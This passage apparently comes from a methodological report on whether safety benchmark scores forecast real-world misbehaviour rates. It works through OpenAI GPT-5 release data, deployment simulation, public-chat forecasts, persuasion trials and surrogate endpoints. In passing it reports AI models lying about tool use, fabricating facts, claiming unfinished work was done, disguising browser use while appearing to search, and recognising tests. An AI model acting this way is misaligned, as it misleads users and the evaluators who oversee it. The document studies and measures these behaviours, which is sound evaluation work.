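Ye and colleagues suggest a check that suits total covariance. It multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio (the true variance of the scores divided by their noise variance) by the square root of the number of instruments. The result measures how much information is available for the correction, and in their simulations extreme estimates became rare once it exceeded 20. For releases, a cautious analyst would use the effective number of releases as the number of instruments.

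| Effective number of releases | Lowest signal-to-noise ratio | Lowest reliability | Largest increase in the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0.91 | 10% |
| 9 | 6.7 | 0.87 | 15% |
| 40 | 3.2 | 0.76 | 32% |
| 78 | 2.3 | 0.69 | 44% |
| 400 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 100% |

The last column shows how much the correction can steepen a slope flattened by independent noise. With nine releases, the check allows only corrections of up to 15 per cent, which are small compared with the other uncertainty. The safety benchmark, with a reliability of 0.51, would need about 370 releases to pass the check.

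The threshold comes from simulations with over a thousand variants, so applying it to nine releases is an extrapolation. The threshold may also be stricter than necessary for reducing average error. Correcting still helped in Li and Ni's simulation with 500 units, where the measure was only 5.6.

An analyst should correct the slope if the measure is above 20 and there is a good estimate of any noise that the scores and harm rates share. The analyst should report the corrected slope with a Fieller interval, or with an Anderson-Rubin interval that allows for direct effects.

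If the measure is below 20 but the scores and harm rates come from separate samples and separate graders, it is better to report the uncorrected slope and the reliability of the scores. A reader who sees a reliability of 0.5 knows that the true slope may be about twice as steep as the reported one.

A developer that only wants to forecast harm can use the previous section's forecasting slope, whose denominator is much less likely to be close to zero. That slope is still informative only if there are enough releases.

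The analyst should not report a slope if the two measurements share noise of unknown size, because the uncorrected slope could have the wrong sign. Nor should the analyst report one if the interval is unbounded or too wide to affect any decision. For P, Q and R, the signal-to-noise ratio is 2.8 and the measure is 2.8 × √3, or about 5. Since slopes from 0.2 to 33 are compatible with the data, the developer should publish the three scores and harm rates with their standard errors, so that others can combine them with data from later releases.

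## A worked case: four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series

Developers seldom publish how often their models misbehave in use, so outsiders can rarely try a comparison across releases on real data. Williams and colleagues, however, give misbehaviour rates for the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For nine kinds of disallowed content, they also give each release's score on a benchmark called Challenging Prompts.

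### Scores and rates in nine categories

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says the company built the benchmark from real conversations that its existing models had handled badly. The score is the percentage of these prompts that a release answers unsafely. Choosing prompts this way can exaggerate how much newer releases have improved. A new model that is just as unsafe overall, but fails on different prompts, will score better than the models whose failures supplied the prompts.

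The harm outcome is the number of incidents per 100,000 responses in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues sampled about 200,000 conversations for each of the first three releases and about 700,000 for GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5 grade the last response in each conversation. Each cell below gives the failure rate on the benchmark, then the incidents per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
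|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.7% / 11.4 | 15.9% / 38.0 | 2.1% / 17.8 | 5.7% / 39.0 |
| Harassment | 24.1% / 32.0 | 29.4% / 70.4 | 19.0% / 56.0 | 21.0% / 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 5.4% / 69.4 | 6.6% / 53.0 | 3.9% / 88.7 | 6.7% / 110.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9% / 2.4 | 8.7% / 9.4 | 0.9% / 7.2 | 3.4% / 12.3 |
| Graphic violence | 9.1% / 7.7 | 14.5% / 11.3 | 9.1% / 11.4 | 16.9% / 13.7 |
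| Self-harm | 5.1% / 5.6 | 7.2% / 5.5 | 4.7% / 5.0 | 1.3% / 3.7 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 1.8% / 35.2 | 4.1% / 19.7 | 2.1% / 24.9 | 2.9% / 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4% / 31.0 | 16.3% / 23.6 | 7.7% / 13.2 | 0.0% / 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% / 0.1 | 0.0% / 2.0 | 0.0% / 0.8 | 0.0% / 4.6 |

GPT-5.1 had the worst benchmark score in six of the nine categories, but the worst rate in use only for harassment.

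Some of the rates rest on very few incidents. The fall in extremism from 2.0 to 0.8 means about two incidents instead of about four. GPT-5's rate of 0.1 would be a fifth of an incident in 200,000 conversations, so it presumably comes from smoothing or a larger sample. The sampling periods also differ in length, from two weeks for GPT-5.4 to fourteen weeks for GPT-5.

### The benchmark's forecasts for GPT-5.4

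To turn benchmark scores into forecasts, Williams and colleagues fitted a separate line for each category through the first three releases:

log(incident rate) = α × log(failure rate) + β

Because both sides are logarithms, the slope α relates proportional changes in the failure rate to proportional changes in incidents. Doubling the failure rate goes with doubling the incidents if α is 1, and with about 41 per cent more incidents if α is 0.5. They then put GPT-5.4's failure rate into each line to get a forecast for that model.

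The forecasts below are theirs. The slopes are new calculations from the rounded figures above, and they reproduce the published forecasts closely.

| Category | Slope through three releases | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.16 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 0.43 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | −0.96 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.36 | 6.6 | 12.3 |
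| Graphic violence | 0.40 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.14 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | −0.60 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.80 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | None | 0.1 | 4.6 |

For sexual content, the line slopes the wrong way, so more benchmark failures predict fewer incidents in use. Among the first three releases, GPT-5.2 failed least on the benchmark but had the most incidents. GPT-5.4 failed more often than GPT-5.2, so the line predicted that incidents would fall from 88.7 to 53.9, but they rose to 110.2.

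The forecast for non-violent wrongdoing went wrong for a different reason. GPT-5.4 passed every prompt, so its failure rate was zero, which has no logarithm. The smoothing formula from the first section replaces zero failures with half a failure, which for about 325 prompts gives a failure rate of 0.15 per cent. That is a fiftieth of GPT-5.2's rate, and with a slope of 0.80 it produces a forecast drop in incidents of more than twentyfold. The forecast therefore depends on the number of prompts in the benchmark. With 100 prompts it would have been about 1.8, and with 1,000 about 0.3.

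Sampling noise in GPT-5.4's score doesn't explain this miss. A model that passes all 325 prompts could plausibly have a true failure rate of up to 0.9 per cent, but even then the line would predict 2.9 incidents, only a quarter of the actual rate.

Every release scored zero on extremism, so the raw scores have no variation from which to estimate a slope. If the smoothed scores had also been identical, the fit would have forecast the average of the past rates, about 0.5. It forecast 0.1 instead, presumably because small differences in how many prompts each release answered made the smoothed scores differ.

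A developer with no benchmark could have assumed that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2, and that guess would have been closer than the benchmark's forecast in five of the nine categories. The forecast was only slightly closer for hate, graphic violence, self-harm and violent wrongdoing. For hate, the forecast was 18.6, GPT-5.2's rate was 17.8, and GPT-5.4's actual rate was 39.0. Where the forecast was least accurate, the guess was much closer. For non-violent wrongdoing, the forecast was 16 times too low, while GPT-5.2's rate of 13.2 was close to correct.

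### Lines through all four releases

Including GPT-5.4 in the fit changes several of the slopes. These are again new calculations, and they count GPT-5.4's zero failures on non-violent wrongdoing as half a failure in 325 prompts.

| Category | Slope through four releases | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Harassment | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Sexual content | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.43 | 0.66 |
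| Graphic violence | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Self-harm | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Violent wrongdoing | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.16 | 0.73 |

Adding one more release changed the slope for non-violent wrongdoing from 0.80 to 0.16 and the slope for sexual content from −0.96 to −0.23. Such swings are normal with so few data points. The 95 per cent intervals are also wide, running from −1.9 to 2.1 for the hate slope and from −2.5 to 1.1 for the violent wrongdoing slope.

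The correlation of 0.97 for self-harm is weak evidence. With only four data points, two unrelated quantities are about equally likely to show any correlation between −1 and 1. A correlation as strong as 0.97, positive or negative, would therefore occur by chance 3 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one in eight independent categories is 22 per cent. The first three releases also had only 10 or 11 self-harm incidents each, so their rates are indistinguishable. The correlation comes almost entirely from GPT-5.4, which had a low score and a slightly lower rate.

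Pooling the seven categories without zeros gives 28 data points and a common slope of 0.24, which means that doubling the failure rate goes with about 18 per cent more incidents. But the points are far from independent, because all seven categories cover the same four releases. The slope also depends on sexual content involving minors, where two of the releases had only about three failures each. Without that category, it falls to 0.10.

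Users' requests and OpenAI's safeguards may also have changed between releases, so the negative slope for violent wrongdoing doesn't mean that failing the benchmark makes a model safer.

### Correcting for noise in the benchmark

The corrections for noise require the number of prompts, which OpenAI's system card doesn't give. It can be estimated from the card's scores, which have three decimal places and must each equal a whole number of passes divided by the number of prompts. Between about 235 and 340 prompts per category would fit the published scores. The forecast of 0.7 for non-violent wrongdoing also suggests roughly 300, because the forecast depends heavily on the number of prompts.

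On the logarithmic scale, a failure rate of p on n prompts has a noise variance of about

(1 − p)/(np)

The denominator is the number of failures, so the noise variance is large when a release rarely fails. GPT-5.2 failed about 7 of 330 hate prompts, which gives a variance of 0.98/7 = 0.14. GPT-5.1 failed about 52, which gives 0.016. The next table averages the noise variance over the four releases, assuming 330 prompts in each category and independent noise.

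| | Hate | Graphic violence | Violent wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured variance | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.133 |
| Noise variance | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.120 |
| Reliability | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Slope before correction | 0.10 | 0.55 | −0.71 |
| Slope after correction | 0.11 | 0.71 | −6.9 |

For hate, the total covariance correction has almost no effect, because the releases' scores differ by far more than the noise. For violent wrongdoing, each release failed only about 6 to 14 prompts, and noise accounts for nearly all of the variation in scores. The corrected slope of −6.9 has the absurd implication that doubling the failure rate cuts incidents by 99 per cent.

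The corrected slope is also very unstable, since small changes in the assumed noise can change its size greatly or reverse its sign. With 340 prompts instead of 330, the slope is −5.5. With 295, the noise variance exceeds the measured variance and the slope becomes positive. If using the same prompts for every release halves the noise, as Wang found for pairs of models on other tests, the slope is −1.3.

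The scores also contain noise from sources other than the prompts. Seven weeks after the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave new scores for the older releases on the same benchmark, and some had changed a great deal.

| Category and release | Failure rate in March | Failure rate in April |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.1 | 16.3% | 1.0% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 | 7.7% | 0.7% |
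| Hate, GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 19.2% |
| Hate, GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 7.3% |
| Sexual content involving minors, GPT-5.2 | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Harassment, GPT-5.2 | 19.0% | 19.0% |

The standard error from sampling prompts is about 0.8 points for a failure rate of 2.1 per cent, so it can't account for a rise to 7.3 per cent. OpenAI notes that it tests the latest versions of earlier models, so the models may have changed, but the graders or prompts may have changed too. The card says GPT-5.5 scored badly on hate because the test wrongly counted its translations of hateful text as failures, although OpenAI's policies allow such translations.

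The two sets of scores give a rough estimate of the total noise. Half the squared difference between the logarithms of the two scores, averaged over GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, gives a noise variance of 0.40 for hate instead of 0.06. Reliability then falls from 0.93 to 0.51, and the corrected slope rises to 0.20. If the models changed between March and April, this estimate overstates the noise.

Even a doubling is small compared with an interval from −1.9 to 2.1. With four releases, the correction is useful mainly for showing which benchmarks barely distinguish the releases. It can't make the slope precise, and it doesn't remove any errors caused by changing traffic or shared graders.

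The scores are also hard to combine over a longer period. In November 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5's failure rate for sexual content involving minors was 4.7 per cent, but the recomputed figure in the first table is 0.9 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that readers should generally not compare its scores with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change.

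### Forecasting by simulating deployment

Williams and colleagues used the benchmark as a baseline for another method, which they call deployment simulation. To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, they took users' conversations with GPT-5.2, cut each off after a user's message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next response. They then graded these responses and used the share showing each kind of misbehaviour as the forecast for that kind.

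The method doesn't require fitting a line to data from past releases, because it measures the new model directly on realistic requests. It also avoids most of the clues that let models recognize a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations.

Nine categories across three changes of release make 27 cases in which to predict whether a rate would rise or fall. The first two rows below are from the paper, and the other two follow from its category-level results.

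| Changes in the rate | Number | Simulation right | Benchmark right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller than 1.5-fold | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| At least 1.5-fold, without extremism | 10 | 9 | 7 |

Simulation was clearly better than the benchmark at predicting the direction of large changes. Part of its lead comes from extremism, where the benchmark gave every release the same score and so could not predict any change. Simulation also predicted both large falls in violent wrongdoing, which the benchmark missed. Neither method predicted the rise in sexual content from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. For small changes, both did little better than chance.

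The benchmark's seven correct predictions depend on which scores one uses. On the March scores, GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2 on hate and on sexual content involving minors, and both rates did rise. On the April scores, GPT-5.4 did better in both categories, so the benchmark would have correctly predicted only five of the 13 large changes.

The simulation can also forecast rates directly. Williams and colleagues compared 60 forecasts with the actual rates, one for each of 20 categories in GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 6.7.

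That correlation across categories is a poor measure of how well a method detects differences between releases, because some problems are far more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 responses per 100,000 and gave unsafe answers about self-harm in fewer than 4, so any method that reflects which problems are common will score well. Across GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 between the simulated and actual rates. Using GPT-5.2's old rates as the prediction gives 0.87, and the median error is about 1.5-fold either way.

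### The preregistered tests

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and tests for GPT-5.4 in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis later. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of incidents, and tested whether the simulation scored better on average than the benchmark line and than GPT-5.2's rates. The p-value is the chance of seeing a lead at least as large as the observed one if neither method were really better.

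Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They later found two mistakes, one of which had weakened the benchmark's forecasts. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look less predictive than they were. They report the results at each stage.

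| Stage | Categories where simulation beat the benchmark | p-value | Categories where it beat the old rates | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 7 of 9 | 0.13 | 11 of 20 | 0.64 |
| Before seeing the results | 8 of 9 | 0.006 | 12 of 20 | 0.20 |
| After corrections | 6 of 9 | 0.047 | 11 of 20 | 0.66 |

Correcting the mistakes was right, even though it weakened the result. But the team says the final comparison with the benchmark should not count as confirmation, despite its p-value below 0.05, because they had already seen the outcomes. The simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change.

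The update also shows that the forecasts are sensitive to details of the simulation. In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI estimated from simulated conversations that disallowed sexual content would appear in 47 responses per 100,000. The updated simulation gave 92, much closer to the actual 110. The harassment estimate, however, fell from 47 to 37, further from the actual 63.

The scoring rule gives most weight to common kinds of misbehaviour, so a few categories decided whether simulation or the old rates scored better overall. Simulation did much worse than the old rate on fabricated facts, predicting 127 when the rate rose from 268 to 322. It did much better on lying about tools, predicting 198 when the rate rose from 65 to 207. Without the fabricated facts category, simulation would have scored better on average.

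Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better in the categories whose rates changed most. Its forecast was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 more stable ones. This comparison favours simulation, since the old rates are by definition at least 1.5-fold out in the first group. A developer also doesn't know before release which categories will change. Still, assuming that rates will stay the same can never predict a sudden rise, such as the one in lying about tools.

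### Where the forecast errors came from

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses the browser as a calculator while appearing to search. Simulation predicted 1.7 incidents per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. With an error this large, a developer could miss a serious problem when deciding whether to release a model.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations from its own period of use. This splits the error into two factors:

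actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / second simulation) × (second simulation / forecast)

The first factor compares the same model on the same kind of traffic, so it reflects differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that work differently. The second factor reflects changes in what people asked and never exceeded about 2.5-fold in either direction.

For calculator hacking, the simulated environment must therefore have caused at least an eightfold error. The two factors can also partly cancel each other out. If the environment halves a forecast and older conversations multiply it by 1.5, the result is only 25 per cent too low.

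Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the environment error arose because the software they used to generate responses differed from the software that serves real users. They say they have since fixed this. Engineers can fix such a fault more easily than they can predict what people will ask next year. But in April 2026, OpenAI still reported "sometimes significant biases" when it compared simulated and actual rates for GPT-5.4 on the same traffic.

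Agents are harder to simulate because they may make hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to simulate the tools' responses, on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. They gave this simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A third model then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6 per cent when the simulator had none of these resources.

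Because rates also drifted while each release was in use, Williams and colleagues conclude that starting from the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts than sampling from a release's whole period of use.

### Simulations with public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. These conversations were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and took place in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two releases would have the higher rate 63.9 per cent of the time.

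Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models, including the older o3. Across all categories, the correlation between the WildChat rates and the actual rates was 0.65, and 95 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rates.

They also ranked the five models within each category, which comes closer to testing whether a measure can tell releases apart. The rankings from WildChat and from real use had an average correlation of 0.57 over 18 categories. For Challenging Prompts, the average correlation with real use was 0.35 over the eight categories where its scores vary. The two figures cover different models and categories, so the gap may not be meaningful, but old public conversations appear to be no worse a guide to real use than a benchmark made from difficult conversations.

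Estimates based on WildChat were poor for misbehaviour that depends on tools or longer tasks. For six such categories, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Most WildChat chats are short, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. Calculator hacking was a partial exception, since GPT-5.1 did it about as often in the WildChat simulation as in real use.

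Outsiders also can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect deception. Withholding this reasoning raised the average error for these kinds of misbehaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. However, forecasts of how often models concealed their uncertainty became about three times worse.

Sheahan and Carroll used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four developers. For the 11 models also tested with Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment test, the two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.97. They caution that both methods may mostly detect common faults, such as invented facts, rather than rare and dangerous behaviour. Misbehaviour rates from real use were not available for the other developers' models, so the agreement between the two tests can't show that either predicts harm.

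## Studies that would give a sounder estimate

OpenAI's four GPT-5 releases served different people at different times, and each release differed from the last in many ways. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning people to models or training models that differ in one planned way.

### Trials with many models

In a multi-model trial, researchers randomly assign each participant to one of many models or to a control group that uses none. All the groups take part over the same weeks, so a change over time in what people ask for can't be mistaken for a difference between models. The difference in outcomes between a model's group and the control group estimates that model's effect, and the researchers can plot these effects against the models' benchmark scores.

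*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial with 25,982 US adults. Each person in the AI group read one message on a policy issue, written by one of 24 language models. A model of average size moved attitudes by 5.8 percentage points. Each doubling in the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) was associated with a further shift of about 0.9 points.

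They also scored each model on whether its messages were legible, on topic and on the assigned side of the issue. This score is the closest thing to a benchmark in the study, and it was the only feature they examined that significantly predicted persuasion. Length and emotional language did not. But GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus both had the maximum score, so it couldn't distinguish between the best models.

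*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger set of experiments, in which 76,977 people in the UK talked with 19 models. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with 1.83 points more persuasion among models the researchers had tuned identically, and 0.32 points more (interval −1.18 to 1.85) among models that developers had tuned in their own ways. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. However, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between models' general capability and their persuasiveness, so the result may depend on which models researchers choose.

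In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 models or no model. He also had experts grade the models' own answers to the analytical tasks, which provides a benchmark that measures almost exactly what the outcome measures. A tenfold increase in compute raised the models' own grades by 0.51 on a seven-point scale, and the best models scored above 6. But people who used a model averaged about 4.3 regardless of which one they had, compared with 3.5 for people without one. Participants improved the weaker models' drafts but made the best models' drafts worse.

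That flat line is less certain than it looks. The grades have a standard deviation of about 1.8, so each group's average has a standard error of about 0.3 if the 14 groups had roughly 40 people each. In an earlier trial with 300 translators, also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in compute.

Total covariance and JIVE are better suited to these trials than to ordinary releases. Random assignment makes each measured effect correct on average, and the spread among participants shows how noisy it is. JIVE is most useful when the quick metric and the outcome come from the same people, because the two measurements can then share noise. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the factual claims in each conversation and used a two-stage regression to relate the counts to persuasion across all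 their randomly assigned conditions. A talkative participant might draw out more claims and also be easier to persuade.

Even so, the slope against benchmark scores is not causal. The trial shows the effect of giving people one model instead of another, but nobody randomly assigned the scores to the models. In the single-message study, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that something they didn't measure could explain the link between their score and persuasion. Interpreting the slope as causal would still require the INSIDE condition.

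The results also depend on the models' instructions. In the UK experiments, telling models to use facts and evidence made them 2.3 points more persuasive on average. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave four models the same instruction in a US trial. GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 points, moving it from second place to last. A slope fitted under one instruction may therefore not hold under another.

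### More models or more people

Suppose a trial has K models with n people each, and the researchers have measured the benchmark scores accurately on separate test items. Let V be the variance of the scores, D the variance of direct effects and P the variance of the outcome among people. If the direct effects are unrelated to the scores, the variance of the estimated slope is roughly

(D + P/n) / (K × V) = D/(K × V) + P/(total people × V)

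The last term depends only on the total number of people, regardless of how the researchers divide them among models. For a fixed total, testing more models with fewer people each therefore gives a more precise slope.

The calculation changes if the score is a quick metric from the same participants, because the two measurements then share noise. If ω is again the covariance of the two measurements across individuals, the noise covariance is ω/n rather than the earlier 4ω/n. This is because each model is tested with its own n participants, and any error in the shared control group shifts every model's effect equally, so it cancels when models are compared.

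The table shows different ways to divide 20,000 people. V, D and the true slope are all 1, and P is 400. A D of 1 is realistic for persuasion because models of the same size in the single-message study typically differed by about 1 point. In the last column, the quick metric has a variance of 400 among people and a covariance of 100 with the outcome.

| Models | People per model | Standard error, separate benchmark | Naive slope, score from the same people |
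|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 800 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 50 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

With a separate benchmark, the slope is right on average in every row, and going from 10 models to 100 halves the standard error. If the score comes from the same people instead, that increase makes the naive slope much worse and the correction less reliable. Ye and colleagues proposed a check in which the value should be above 20, but it is 16 with 10 models and 2.5 with 400.

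It is therefore best to measure the scores separately from the participants and spend the budget on more models, as long as the models are different enough. Extra versions from the same developer add less information. If the score has to come from the participants, each group needs to be large enough to keep the noise small.

Adding readers doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of messages. In the single-message study, each model wrote only 30 messages, and their persuasiveness had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Even with unlimited readers, each model's average would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. Conversations avoid this problem because every participant gets new text.

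### Randomised rollouts

A developer can run a similar experiment on its own users. For a few weeks after a launch, it keeps a random group on the old version and gives everyone else the new one. Graders who don't know which version produced a response then look for harm in both groups. Both groups have the same news, season and marketing, so the difference in harm per conversation is the effect of the new version.

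Such experiments need a great deal of data. *Policy Learning with Weak Signals* (Koch, Chou and colleagues, 2026) notes that effects in digital experiments tend to be small relative to measurement error, even with millions of users. The problem is worse when harms are rare. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 15 incidents per 100,000 conversations, a developer would have to grade about 1.1 million independent conversations from each version. To detect a fall from 2 to 1 per million, it would need about 24 million from each version.

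A new version also changes several things at once. Peysakhovich and Eckles note that researchers call such changes "fat hand" interventions, and that separating the effects of several variables takes at least as many experiments as variables. A developer can separate some of them in a single rollout by assigning the model and its safeguards independently. These are invented incidents per 100,000 conversations:

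| | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 13 |
| New model | 26 | 17 |

An ordinary rollout would show only that harm fell by 3, from 20 to 17. The full table shows that the new model raised harm by 4 to 6 and that the safeguards more than offset this increase. However, a developer can't responsibly pair a highly capable model with weak safeguards if the possible harm is severe.

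Each rollout provides only one data point on the relationship between scores and harm, and a developer may have only a few rollouts a year. A rollout is more immediately useful for testing a forecast that the developer made from the benchmark before launch. If the forecast is wrong, changes in traffic can't explain the error.

Companies are often reluctant to keep some users on an old model. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, attributes this to maintenance costs and an inconsistent product, and proposes a method for cases where everyone gets the new version at once. The method relies on a model being better at some tasks than others. Suppose a version scores 80 for coding and 60 for writing. Someone who spends 90 per cent of their time on coding and the rest on writing experiences an average quality of 78, while someone with the opposite split experiences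 62. Comparing people who use the same version removes the effect of publicity and anything else that affects all its users equally.

The method uses each person's mix of tasks from an earlier period, because people may move towards tasks the new version does well. Tribbia tested it on 100,000 simulated users whose true response to quality was 1.0. The estimate was 0.88, and dividing it by the reliability of the task shares (0.861) gave 1.02. Ignoring the version gave 0.63, and using the current mix of tasks gave 0.62. For session length, where the true value was 0.400, the same correction made the estimate worse, raising it from 0.396 to 0.459, because errors in the task shares hadn't lowered that estimate.

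The method assumes that coders and writers would behave alike at equal quality, after adjusting for their earlier engagement and other known differences. The simulated users met this assumption by design. It would be harder to defend in a study of harm, because someone who asks for medical advice faces different dangers from someone who asks for code, however good the model is. Adding users also does not correct errors in the quality scores, because the same errors apply to everyone using a given version.

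### Models that differ by design

Researchers can also train copies of one base model with recipes that differ in a single respect, such as the share of safety examples in the data. They can repeat each recipe with different seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training, to measure how much the score and the harm rate vary by chance.

Here are invented results for three recipes with two seeds each.

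| Recipe | Scores | Harm rates | Average score | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 and 11 | 12 and 20 | 9 | 16 |
| B | 10 and 14 | 16 and 24 | 12 | 20 |
| C | 13 and 17 | 20 and 28 | 15 | 24 |

Across the recipe averages, the scores have a variance of 9 and a covariance with harm of 12, so the naive slope is 12/9 = 1.33. Within each recipe, the two seeds differ by 4 on score and 8 on harm. The noise in a two-seed average has a variance of 4²/4 = 4 and a covariance of 4 × 8/4 = 8. Subtracting this noise gives a slope of (12 − 8)/(9 − 4) = 0.8.

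Unlike in a comparison of releases, luck between training runs counts as noise here, because the developer wants to know what changing the recipe would do. The seeds also capture ordinary sampling noise if the researchers test each one on fresh items, but they don't reveal a grader's bias towards one recipe's style.

The identically tuned models in the UK persuasion experiments come close to this design, although each base model was pre-trained only once. The experiments also show why it helps to change the suspected cause directly. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much each model persuaded people and what share of its claims were accurate, as a truthfulness benchmark might. The figures below are in percentage points.

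| Change | Accurate claims | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of the older version | −12.5 | +3.5 |
| Llama models with a second model choosing the most persuasive replies | −2.2 | +2.3 |
| Llama models trained on persuasive conversations | +4.9 | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.1 405B told to invent facts | −2.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |

The first two rows suggest that less accurate models persuade better. For the last row, the researchers lowered accuracy on purpose, and persuasion didn't rise. At the rate implied by the two GPT-4o versions, it should have risen by about 0.7 points. Inaccuracy therefore looks more like a by-product of whatever made the models persuasive than a cause of their persuasiveness, though this test changed accuracy only slightly.

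Repeating the full training of a leading model with several seeds would be extremely expensive, so researchers would probably vary only the final tuning or use small models. A slope estimated on small models might not hold for larger ones. Changing one part of the training can also affect several behaviours, including some that the benchmark doesn't measure. The experiment then gives the causal effect of that change on harm, but not necessarily the effect of the score.

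### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have decades of experience with this problem. A surrogate endpoint is a quick measurement, such as tumour size, that stands in for an outcome such as survival. Michael Daniels and Michael Hughes set out a way to test surrogates across many randomised trials in *Meta-analysis for the evaluation of potential surrogate markers* (1997). They treated each trial's two estimated effects as true effects plus noise, allowed that noise to be correlated, and fitted

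true effect on outcome = α + β × true effect on surrogate + scatter

For a perfect surrogate, α and the scatter are zero and β is not zero, so a treatment that doesn't change the surrogate doesn't change the outcome either. In a comparison of AI releases, the scatter corresponds to direct effects.

*The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Marc Buyse and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes the association between a surrogate and an outcome among individual patients from the association, across trials, between the effects of treatment on each. The first can be strong when the second is weak. For example, users who click more may also buy more, even if changes that raise clicks reduce purchases.

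Patients have died because doctors confused the two. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, researchers randomly assigned patients to one of two such drugs, encainide or flecainide, or to a placebo. They enrolled only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. By 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

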